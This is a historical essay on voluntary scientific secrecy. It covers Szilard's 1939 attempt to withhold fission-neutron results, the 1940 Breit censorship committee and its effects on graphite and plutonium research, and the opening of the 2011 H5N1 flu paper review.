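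Szilard's interest in Paris grew partly out of a misunderstanding. In late January he learned of a telegram to a visiting physicist, which a secretary at Columbia had opened by mistake. In it Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot-Curie, said that Joliot-Curie's experiments were secret. Szilard assumed they were experiments on fission neutrons. Weart found that Joliot-Curie had not yet begun work on fission when the visitor left Paris, so nobody knows what the telegram was about. By the time Szilard acted on his guess, however, Joliot-Curie was experimenting on fission neutrons.

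On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie. The letter, preserved in their correspondence, is surprisingly hesitant. Szilard explained that he was writing only so that Joliot-Curie would understand a cable he might have to send in some weeks. If fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction would be possible and might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. Some physicists in America had discussed keeping such results out of the journals and asking colleagues in England and France to do the same. They had not reached a conclusion, and he would cable if they did. He added that Fermi would perhaps be the first to get reliable results.

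Szilard later remembered his letter to Joliot-Curie as firmer than it was. In *Reminiscences* he says he told Joliot-Curie that nothing should be published if the neutrons turned out to exist, and according to a note filed with the correspondence, he suggested that the French help keep positive results secret. The letter contains no such request. It comes closest in its last lines, where Szilard promises that if Joliot-Curie decided some things should not be published, physicists in America would seriously consider his opinion.

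Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He mentioned that he was trying to understand fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy. The French now had a tentative letter from Szilard about a cable that might never come, and a letter from Fermi, a much more eminent physicist, which implied that laboratories were racing to understand fission.

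Weeks went by without a cable. Lew Kowarski, the third member of the Paris team, recalled that they decided the idea had probably been abandoned and "simply published."

### March: the same result on both sides of the Atlantic

At Columbia, Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium. He teamed up with Walter Zinn, who had already built suitable detecting equipment there. They used speed to distinguish neutrons released by fission from those produced by their source. Radium inside a block of beryllium produces slow neutrons, which can split uranium, so any fast neutrons would have to come from fission. On 3 March they looked for fast neutrons and found them in an afternoon. Fermi's group then borrowed the same neutron source and confirmed the result with a different experimental design.

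The Columbia physicists finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Despite the alarming news, they sent their papers to the American journal *Physical Review* the next day.

About three days later Szilard and Fermi met in Washington with Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee. Szilard and Teller wanted to hold the papers back. The idea repelled Fermi, who considered publication basic to scientific morality. But after a long argument he said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority. He then arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

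Then they heard that the French team had reported in *Nature*, the British weekly, that fission releases neutrons. Weart dates the paper to 16 March, but the footnotes to *Reminiscences* give 18 March. The later date fits better, since the team's next paper in *Nature* came out on 22 April, exactly five weeks after 18 March.

Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the French had not published the most important fact, the number of neutrons. They agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, a respected physicist who handled the group's administrative affairs. Pegram took some time to decide. Others at Columbia told him that restricting publication would be futile and would breach scientific custom.

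### The cable of 31 March

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to get everyone else to agree to secrecy. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, was a close friend of Halban's, so on 31 March he and Szilard drafted a telegram to Halban under Weisskopf's name. It arrived eight weeks after the letter that had promised a telegram.

The message informed the French that various physicists had sent papers on the same subject to *Physical Review* before the French note appeared, and had agreed to delay them. It asked whether Joliot-Curie would also delay publication "until further notice". Under the terms outlined earlier, journals would record the date of each paper but not print it until publication was certain to do no harm, and the cooperating laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts. The plan did not specify who would judge when the danger had passed.

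Weisskopf sent a similar telegram to Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, asking for help with *Nature* and the *Proceedings* of the Royal Society. He justified the plan by citing a "remote but not negligible chance of grave misuse in Europe". The Hungarian physicist Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge, asking him to support Blackett. Wigner explained the trust problem described earlier, saying that American scientists were willing to cooperate but realised they might lose out if colleagues elsewhere published and they did not.

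Support came quickly:

- Blackett and another prominent British physicist, John Cockcroft, agreed to back the plan, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.
- Bohr, who was visiting America, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and thought it would be difficult or impossible to hide important results from military experts. He went along with the plan anyway, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing. He apparently did not post it at once.
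- Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers.
- Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois joined, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley probably heard of the plan on a visit to New York on 3 April.
- John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, also joined. Nearly all important American physics papers crossed his desk, so he could put anyone else who wrote about fission neutrons in touch with the organisers.

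Tate was arguably the most valuable recruit, because the organisers did not know everyone in America who might make the discovery but could expect most of them to submit a paper to him. They had no similar arrangement for all of Europe, though *Nature* would have covered much of it.

### Why the French refused

The first reply arrived around 5 April. The team called the proposal "very reasonable" but said it came too late. They had learned the week before that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work. They also said that Szilard's promised cable had never come.

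Szilard answered the next day that Roberts had found only delayed neutrons, which was harmless, and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. He said the Americans had so far held back their own papers, and asked whether the French would do the same or thought everything should be published. Joliot's final answer came on 6 or 7 April: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now regards Joliot."

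The press report had caused confusion between two kinds of neutron. Roberts's neutrons came from the radioactive fragments some seconds after fission, and there were too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. The neutrons that Paris and Columbia had found came out at the moment of splitting. But a second Science Service release, on 16 March, described the French result as a confirmation of Roberts's. The French probably saw it, and would have read that an American group had beaten them to their discovery and that the secret was out. Szilard's correction was accurate, but by then the French had other reasons to refuse.

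Joliot-Curie believed strongly in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. They expected the private copies to leak, and they thought German and Soviet scientists surely knew already that chain reactions were important. Weart assembled these reasons largely from later testimony, especially Kowarski's.

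The French also hoped to develop nuclear power for industry, and feared that they would struggle to raise funds if others published first. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview*, recorded in 1964, Joliot-Curie had recently received a building and some money for a new research centre at the Collège de France, and had been hiring staff and buying equipment. Kowarski, aged 32, was living on two-thirds of a research scholarship and his pay as Joliot-Curie's part-time secretary. Giving up credit for a major discovery would have been a considerable sacrifice, especially for him.

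The French also thought little of the people asking. As far as they knew, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the fringes of the Columbia physics community. Weart suggests that they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. This was probably the easiest problem to fix, because Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February and could have written again, and Bohr had already agreed to cooperate. But both went along with the plan without much believing in it, and neither tried to persuade the French.

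Finally, the French did not expect an atomic bomb for many years, if ever, which was reasonable on the evidence they had. Physicists then pictured a bomb made of tons of natural uranium and thought it would not work, and Weart says they were right. Nobody had seriously considered separating a large quantity of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, and nobody had discovered plutonium. As late as 16 April, Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that making a bomb would take a country's entire effort. The French were therefore being asked to accept a certain loss to avoid a danger that most experts considered remote.

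Joliot-Curie gave a shorter explanation in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He wrote that the request had greatly embarrassed him, since he was one of the first to understand Szilard's reasons. He said he had refused only because people other than the French and those Szilard had been able to warn were working on the question, and because journals and newspapers in France and abroad were clearly explaining what fission could mean for energy. He supported an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject.

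The letter is the best contemporary evidence of his motives, but it was a polite refusal to a colleague, so he was unlikely to dwell on money or on Szilard's low standing. He claimed to agree in principle, which is hard to reconcile with the later accounts of his dislike of secrecy. His condition was also close to impossible to meet, because "every laboratory", taken literally, included the German laboratories from which the plan was meant to keep the results.

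Smyth gives another explanation in the US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. He writes that Joliot-Curie refused "apparently" because *Physical Review* had published one letter, sent in before all the Americans had joined. That may have been Roberts's letter on the same delayed-neutron work, but Joliot-Curie's cable complained of a press release, not a journal article. Smyth also lists Fermi among the instigators of the restrictions, although Fermi had resisted them from the start, so the account is not a reliable guide to who supported them. Doubts about the other parties, the funding and the whole idea of secrecy would have remained even if Roberts had published nothing. Blaming a single letter therefore makes the failure look too much like bad luck that faster organisation could have prevented.

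### Whether Joliot-Curie broke anything

Joliot-Curie had made the discovery himself and never agreed to keep it secret, though accounts of the episode sometimes suggest that he went back on a commitment. Badash and colleagues write that his team submitted its first paper "disregarding Szilard's plea for censorship". At that point, the team had received only Szilard's letter of 2 February, which made no such plea and said that a cable would follow if anyone decided to act. The actual request came on 31 March, about two weeks after the paper was published. Joliot-Curie discussed it at length with his colleagues and refused.

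The people who had agreed to withhold their results largely did so until they dropped the plan. When Fermi heard about the French paper, he immediately wanted to publish, but he waited for Pegram's decision.

Some days after the French refusal, Pegram decided that any attempt at secrecy was hopeless. According to Weart, Pegram did not know how many others Szilard and his friends had won over. Szilard adds a story that Pegram told him later. Rabi had visited Illinois, discovered that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had already leaked across the country. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber himself and sworn him to secrecy. The story is third-hand, but it closely resembles what happened in Paris, where people also mistook something harmless for a leak and then saw little point in keeping quiet. A secret plan is prone to this mistake because outsiders cannot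 see who has joined or tell whether someone learned the results in confidence or through a leak.

Szilard cabled Joliot-Curie that the Columbia papers would be published, and they appeared in *Physical Review* on 15 April, thirty days after submission. The Berkeley physicists often pressed the same journal for rapid publication, by which they meant about two weeks. Szilard therefore probably delayed the Columbia papers by only about two weeks.

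### Could Columbia have stayed silent alone?

Szilard thought Columbia should have kept withholding its results even after the first French paper. He argued that Joliot-Curie "would have to come around" if it did, because the Americans could read the French results while he could not read theirs.

This had some force in late March, because the number of neutrons released per fission was still unpublished and many other steps to a bomb remained. If laboratories in America, Britain and Denmark had exchanged manuscripts without including Paris, the French might have fallen behind over a year or two. Sharing results only among members gives outsiders a reason to join that an appeal to conscience alone does not.

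But the pressure would have worked only if the French team had needed what the Columbia physicists knew, and in April it did not. The French had found the neutrons on their own, and on 7 April, at about the time of their final refusal, they sent *Nature* their own estimate of how many there were. If the Columbia physicists had stayed silent, the French would have had the public credit and a better claim on the money they wanted for nuclear power. Szilard's arrangement for dating papers would eventually have protected the Americans' claims to priority, but nobody could say when.

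While Joliot-Curie kept publishing in *Nature*, which German physicists could also read, Columbia could have kept secret only the results that Paris had not reached. Withholding those could still be worthwhile, and American physicists did so from 1940 without waiting for everyone else to agree. But in April 1939, withholding the Columbia papers would have kept the neutron number secret for about a week, until the next French paper appeared.

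Fermi's position also had a weakness, because he treated the secret as either fully revealed or not revealed at all, when the March paper had shown only that the neutrons existed. Szilard was right that something remained to protect, but he probably overestimated his influence over the one group outside the plan that was just as far along.

### What the April paper set off

*Nature* published the second French paper on 22 April. Its estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission was well above the true value, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Within a week, governments in two countries were acting on the paper.

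In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education after a colleague at Göttingen gave a talk on a possible "uranium burner". The ministry put Abraham Esau, president of the national bureau of standards, in charge of a conference, which met on 29 April and decided to obtain all the uranium in the country. Esau also banned the export of uranium compounds. Separately, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. By that summer the German army had an office for nuclear research. Badash and colleagues cite the judgement that no other power had a military office devoted solely to fission when war broke out.

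In Britain the paper alarmed George Thomson of Imperial College London, who warned the government and began experiments with uranium. On 26 April the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. The Belgian mining company had little in stock because it had recently shipped a large amount to America, but its president agreed to tell Britain about any unusual interest in the metal. But by September the government's chief scientific adviser thought a bomb impossible, and British work nearly stopped before new calculations revived it in 1940.

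The evidence for the Soviet Union is thinner. Weart says only that news of the French work may have helped prompt Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium. Badash and colleagues are more confident that Soviet scientists reacted to the news. They repeat a report that the physicist Igor Tamm told students that a bomb could now destroy a city within a radius of perhaps ten kilometres.

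Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously". Both claims seem too strong. Even if Paris had agreed, Szilard would still have had to convince Pegram, keep the support of a reluctant Fermi, and bring Berkeley in properly. The agreement would also have excluded the German laboratories by design, although fission had been discovered in Germany. Those laboratories had already read in the March paper that fission released neutrons, so they knew to count the neutrons next.

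Other physicists could probably have counted the neutrons before long. Weart names only Paris and Columbia as having tried such an experiment, but in early February Lawrence wrote to colleagues that Luis Alvarez at Berkeley had been looking for the neutrons too. At least three groups were therefore interested within weeks of the discovery. Szilard's experiment took only an afternoon once he had the radium, the beryllium and Zinn's equipment.

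Other work would also have drawn attention to the subject. In June Siegfried Flügge, of the Berlin institute where Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission, published an article on whether nuclear energy had practical uses. He calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, in an exceedingly violent explosion. Flügge was reviewing research from around the world, and would have had less material if the Americans and the French had withheld their results. The same month Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, worked out a formula for the smallest mass of uranium that could sustain a chain reaction. He had doubts about publishing it, but went ahead after deciding that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely.

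This evidence suggests that the agreement would have delayed official programmes by some months, but is unlikely to have delayed them by years. A few months could still have been useful. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *World War II* dates the last open French publication to about September 1939, when war broke out and the French work became secret. An agreement made in early April would have had to last only about five months in France. But the April paper alerted Britain as well as Germany, so withholding it would have slowed both. Germany never built a bomb, but nobody in 1939 could have been sure that it wouldn't.

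Szilard soon took a calmer view of the failure to agree on secrecy. On 5 July he thanked Joliot-Curie for his April letter and said he very much regretted that a common policy had not been possible. But he wrote that the "really dangerous questions" had not yet come up. If they did, physicists might still be able to set up "a sort of second line of defense" by stopping certain kinds of publication.

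## The fission secrecy that held from 1940

American physicists set up Szilard's fallback secrecy arrangement within a year, and this one held. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing almost as before, so German readers could learn a good deal from American journals.

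### Papers withheld one at a time

Szilard first hoped that the government would take charge. In October 1939, after Szilard and Albert Einstein had warned him about fission, President Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard asked Briggs to do something about secrecy. He also suggested a fund to supplement the salaries of physicists who were not yet established, because withholding papers would harm their careers more than those of their seniors. Weart thinks Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia.

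Briggs's committee left secrecy to the physicists, and the government would take no action itself. At one of the committee's rare meetings, on 27 April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, a Navy observer, suggested that the uranium scientists censor themselves as much as they thought necessary.

Szilard had already begun withholding research, starting with his own. In February he finished a long set of calculations on how a nuclear reactor would behave, which indicated a strong possibility that one could be built. He sent the paper to *Physical Review* and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked closely with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, even though it was already in proof.

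Fermi was harder to persuade. He and Anderson had been measuring how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap and plentiful, and the measurement suggested that it absorbed very few neutrons. When Szilard proposed keeping the figure secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", as Szilard recalled. But Pegram, who had decided against secrecy in 1939, now had second thoughts and asked Fermi to withhold the result, and Fermi did.

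In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard his paper on getting energy from uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not split easily. Turner had worked out that a uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron should turn, in a few steps, into a new element, later named plutonium, that does split easily. A reactor would produce plutonium, and chemists could extract it because it differs chemically from uranium. Separating the rare uranium-235 from uranium-238 is far more laborious because the two are chemically identical. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of that separation at about 60 per cent of the whole American bomb budget.

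Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official secrecy scheme existed. There was no such scheme, but Turner asked *Physical Review* to delay publication.

On 15 June the same journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium, which was the first step of the process in Turner's unpublished paper. They were interested in new elements and had not seen any connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

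McMillan and Abelson were holdouts in the sense used earlier, though they did not know that others were withholding papers. Szilard's method of contacting authors one by one could not deal with such cases, because it relied on somebody noticing in time that a paper was dangerous. Those who had seen the withheld work were best placed to notice.

### Gregory Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had come to support secrecy through long conversations with Szilard and Wigner. He had also just joined the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him a seat in its working arm, the National Research Council. He argued there for censorship, and despite some scepticism the council appointed a committee on publications. Smyth dates his proposal to April 1940 and Weart to around the beginning of June. Both could be roughly right if Breit raised the idea in April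 and put it into practice in June.

The full Reference Committee, under L. P. Eisenhart, covered every field of possible military interest. Breit ran its uranium subcommittee, whose other members were Pegram, Wigner, Briggs, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Jesse Beams. Breit wrote to the journal editors without waiting for instructions.

Under his plan, authors submitted papers as usual. An editor who doubted whether to publish a fission paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit mailed it to the members of the subcommittee, collected their opinions and told the editor the outcome. The subcommittee cleared some papers as harmless. The others went only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

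The editors and leading scientists agreed to this arrangement, although no law backed it. Within a few weeks, according to Weart, the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Smyth reports that the country's scientists cooperated completely, but he was writing an official history in 1945 and had good reason to be generous.

The arrangement soon covered a much more serious secret than the one that had got out in June. In January 1941 a Berkeley group that included McMillan and Glenn Seaborg submitted a letter to *Physical Review* reporting signs of element 94 (plutonium), and in March Seaborg and two colleagues submitted another confirming it. The journal held both letters for five years.

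Scientists who withheld their papers still got credit for them. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reproduces the correspondence from spring 1946. John Tate, still the journal's editor, wanted to print 18 letters and articles that had been voluntarily withheld, and he consulted Richard Tolman, who had recently chaired the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that neither an author nor the editor had a legal duty to ask anyone, though a prudent editor would. Many of the papers appeared that April, including the two on plutonium, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951. They were lucky that no rival had found plutonium and published first. Breit's committee could preserve the date of a discovery but could not stop a foreign laboratory from taking the credit in the meantime.

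### What had changed since 1939

For his scheme, Breit borrowed the ideas of using journals as gatekeepers and recording dates from Szilard's 1939 plan. Both were useful, but they had not been enough to make Szilard's plan succeed.

The most obvious change was the war, though war by itself didn't produce secrecy in America. As the French army was collapsing, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Yet the war had already been going on for more than half a year when Fermi lost his temper over the carbon figure, and Briggs's committee had still done nothing.

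The request also carried more weight with editors than one from two refugees at Columbia, because it now came from a professor writing on behalf of the National Research Council, with Pegram and Urey on the subcommittee.

Breit also needed the agreement of physicists in only one country instead of four. By mid-1940 the war, not Szilard's efforts, had stopped the French and British laboratories from publishing. An American physicist who held back a paper no longer had to worry about whether Joliot-Curie would publish. He had to trust only his American colleagues, whose papers went through the same few editors as his own.

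The committee also dealt with the unilateralist's curse, by taking the decision to publish away from individual authors. Until June 1940, a paper came out unless its author had qualms or Szilard persuaded him to withhold it. After that, if the editor had doubts about a paper, it came out only if a group of informed people thought it safe.

These changes came within weeks of each other, so the record can't show how much each contributed. The war probably mattered most, since it also removed the foreign holdouts and made senior Americans willing to lend their names.

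### How voluntary secrecy became state secrecy

The physicists soon had government help in keeping their work secret. On 27 June 1940, only weeks after Breit began writing to editors, Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a body of civilian scientists working on weapons, which took over Briggs's committee. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how the NDRC set out to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. Its members and staff swore an oath of allegiance, and chief investigators signed secrecy pledges. In August it adopted the Army's and Navy's classification rules. It also required security clearances for key employees and told each person only what his task required.

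Laboratories came under these rules when they accepted government money. Columbia's first contract under the new committee, for $40,000, ran from 1 November 1940. From about then, Fermi and Szilard were working under government secrecy as well as their own. Some researchers elsewhere stayed outside government secrecy for longer, and Tate still counted the plutonium letters of early 1941 as voluntarily withheld.

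In the interview with Grace, Wellerstein describes the move to secrecy as a gradual one, with four stages between 1939 and 1943. Individuals first censored themselves, then the journals did it for the whole community, then civilian officials took over, and finally the Army did. *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein's online collection of archival papers, includes a March 1942 note in which Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy" for the bomb project. The Army took charge that June.

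Another of these papers shows how far official thinking had moved from voluntary restraint. In February 1942 the Navy denied the physicist Arthur Compton a clearance because he had signed petitions it considered radical. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, overruled it. He argued that it was safer to bring a doubtful scientist into the project, under oath and observation, than to leave him outside and free to talk. He thought that if the bomb came close to working, it would be wise to do the same with nearly every physicist in the country who knew the subject.

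Breit's committee still formally existed in June 1945, but by then it had almost nothing to read because most physicists had gone into war work. Secrecy therefore relied on voluntary cooperation alone for less than a year at Columbia and perhaps two years elsewhere, before oaths and contracts supported it. That period was much shorter than the whole war, though still far longer than the two weeks or so that Szilard achieved in 1939.

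### The carbon figure and the German reactor

The strongest claim for the 1940 secrecy concerns Fermi's figure for carbon's neutron absorption, which he wanted to publish. German scientists made their own measurement, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist makes a similar argument.

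Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the usual version of this story, in which a blunder by the physicist Walther Bothe cost Germany a reactor. In January 1941 Bothe and a colleague, Peter Jensen, put a neutron source inside a sphere of the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity, and measured how far the neutrons spread. The calculation was

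σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²)

The absorption cross-section, σₐ, measures how readily a nucleus captures a neutron, and the scattering cross-section, σₛ, measures how readily it deflects one. N is the number of atoms in a given volume, and L is the typical distance the neutrons travelled, about 36 centimetres. Physicists give cross-sections in barns, a tiny unit of area, or in millibarns (thousandths of a barn). Bothe used the accepted value of 4 barns for σₛ, but the correct value is about 4.9, so his absorption figure was about a fifth too high. The Americans used nearly the same wrong value.

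Bothe then burned some of the graphite, measured how much the ash absorbed, and subtracted that to get a figure for pure carbon. But the worst impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons ferociously, and much of it had escaped during the burning. He therefore blamed the carbon for absorption that was due to boron. The figures in millibarns were:

| What the figure refers to | Absorption (mb) |
|---|---|
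| Pure carbon, Heisenberg's prediction, 1939–40 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Pure carbon, modern value for these conditions | 3.2 |
| Highest value at which a reactor could work, German estimate | 7.8 |
| German graphite, corrected | 7.7 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor, corrected | 4.1 |

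Bothe was badly wrong about pure carbon, but he was right that German graphite was unsuitable. Even by the corrected figure, that graphite was barely within the limit, and a reactor built from it would have been impractically large.

The Germans also found the mistake without Fermi's help. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected boron in the graphite. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged this but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Coke of every kind was scarce, and the steel industry needed it. With the war in Russia going badly, the army wanted only projects that would soon be useful, and it handed the uranium work to a civilian ministry.

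The secret figure also left the matter unsettled for the people who had it. Park and colleagues think Fermi almost certainly got 3.0 by mistake, since the commercial graphite he probably used would have absorbed more neutrons. By early 1941 Fermi and Szilard were puzzling over missing boron, as Bothe was, and Szilard thought beryllium or heavy water looked more promising. The Americans succeeded after physicists learned in the winter of 1941–42 that a small Pennsylvania firm was using unusually pure coke from a nearby refinery. In May 1942 a test pile of the firm's graphite reached k = 0.995, just short of a chain reaction. The government then commandeered the largest manufacturer's capacity to make an even purer version.

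Publication might still have helped Germany a little. It would have supported Heisenberg's prediction and given Bothe good reason to suspect impurities in his graphite at once, rather than carbon itself. That could have saved a few months and might have prompted a search for better material before the army lost interest. A manager at Siemens, whose subsidiary made the graphite, claimed in 1947 that it could have supplied a small quantity of a purer grade in 1940. But the Americans wanted 250 tons for their first reactor, and even with the published measurement, Germany would have lacked the coke to make that much.

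According to Ord, Soviet scientists published their own favourable assessment of graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, but the countries that could have used it appear not to have noticed. Secrecy also kept Fermi's result from friendly countries. The British, following the French scientists who had escaped to England, thought carbon an unlikely choice until the Americans told them otherwise.

### How long the plutonium idea stayed secret

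Turner's paper gives a more direct measure of lead time. Turner had the idea in May 1940. Ord dates the same idea to July 1940 in Germany and early 1941 in Britain, while the Soviet Union learned of it from spies in 1943. Withholding the paper therefore gained nearly three years over the Soviet Union, but about two months over Germany, the country that worried Szilard most.

McMillan and Abelson's paper was published, but it seems to have done little damage at first. It appeared a few weeks before the Germans had the idea and may have helped them, but Ord thinks that countries still lacking the discovery overlooked it at the time. Soviet scientists went back to it three years later, after spies had told them why it mattered. As with graphite, German scientists had much of the knowledge but lacked the means to use it. The German group had made neptunium by May 1941 and looked for plutonium,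 but had no neutron source strong enough to produce a detectable amount.

### What the silence gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through some recent foreign journals for articles on nuclear physics and found none. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary piece, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and that their results were secret. He wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research and build a bomb. In 1943, after Soviet intelligence confirmed that the West had a nuclear project, the authorities recalled him from the front.

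Flerov's inference was sound, but the Soviet government could learn from it only that somebody thought the subject important. The spies supplied the technical content, and they would probably have reported the Western project even if he had not written. His letter may have made officials more willing to believe them.

The Americans did little to hide that they were withholding research. TIME magazine reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all scientific publications. It also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of material. From 1943 the government also asked newspapers to refrain voluntarily from mentioning atomic energy. Wellerstein observes in *Physics Today* that trying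 to censor something draws attention to it.

Breit's committee could not easily have avoided this. It let harmless papers through, which gave some cover, but most of the leading nuclear physicists had moved to secret war work and stopped writing papers. Their names would have vanished from the journals even without a censor. Only plausible decoy papers under those names might have fooled a reader as alert as Flerov, and nobody seems to have tried that.

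### What Szilard's efforts achieved

Secrecy also slowed the Americans. In December 1945 Szilard told the US Senate that rules against sharing information between groups had kept his colleagues from realising, in the autumn of 1940, that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who shared more freely, told them in the middle of 1941. Szilard claimed that without the delay America would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He was campaigning against such rules at the time, and he blamed the government's system rather than the withholding of papers, though some of the same people worked on both. Quist thinks that Breit's secretiveness about fast-neutron research probably contributed to a significant delay. Breit left the bomb project in May 1942, partly because he found his colleagues too lax about security.

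According to MIRI's summary of her 2015 case study, Katja Grace credits Szilard with keeping many sensitive results out of print and encouraging others to do the same. Grace concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning averaged over the ways events might have gone. But they may not have made much difference, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. The later work on graphite fits this estimate well. Nobody in 1940 knew that Germany would run short of coke or that its army would lose interest, so withholding the papers was a sensible precaution even if it turned out to be largely unnecessary.

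Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's most important contribution was the secrecy campaign, more than the patent or the letter to Roosevelt, because it got physicists used to thinking about security and grew into permanent institutions. The physicists who built those institutions had expected the secrecy to be temporary.

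## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The American physicists who stopped publishing in 1940 did so while much of the world was at war. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two groups of flu researchers for similar restraint in peacetime. Board members themselves compared the two cases in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Both groups and their journals all complied, holding the papers back for several months until spring 2012, when the board and then the US government decided that both should be published.

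### What the two groups had found

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997. It rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but it is often fatal. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal.

Health officials feared that the virus might evolve to spread easily between people, but nobody knew whether it could. Some experts thought the risk was low because only other kinds of flu had caused pandemics. In 2006 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, called for experiments to investigate, and the NIH then paid for several. Ron Fouchier led one project at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University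 of Tokyo, led another. The two groups worked separately and used different methods, and each produced a virus derived from H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people.

If H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, governments had good reason to prepare for a pandemic. But the same papers might help somebody make such a virus on purpose. Nobody knew how either virus would behave in humans, though Kawaoka's looked less dangerous because it did not kill the ferrets.

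Fouchier announced his result in a keynote lecture at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. He and his colleagues say they described the data "although not in complete detail", after consulting NIH staff and the organisers. At about the same time, he submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature* in Britain. Anyone who heard about the lecture therefore knew the result was possible before any security reviewer had read either paper. Physicists had been in much the same position after the first French paper of March 1939, when the central fact was public but there were still details to protect.

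### The board's first decision

After the anthrax letters of 2001, scientists expected the government to start censoring biology, and many of them lobbied for a system in which researchers would regulate themselves with help from an expert board. The result was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only give advice, and only when officials asked for it. In 2005, the board reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus and recommended publishing both.

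On 12 October 2011 couriers delivered the two H5N1 manuscripts to eight board members, with instructions to destroy them after review. According to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* article republished by Scientific American, the rest of the 22 voting members and two dozen advisers soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive. The members later wrote that they had been unanimous. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, adopted the advice and announced it on 20 December.

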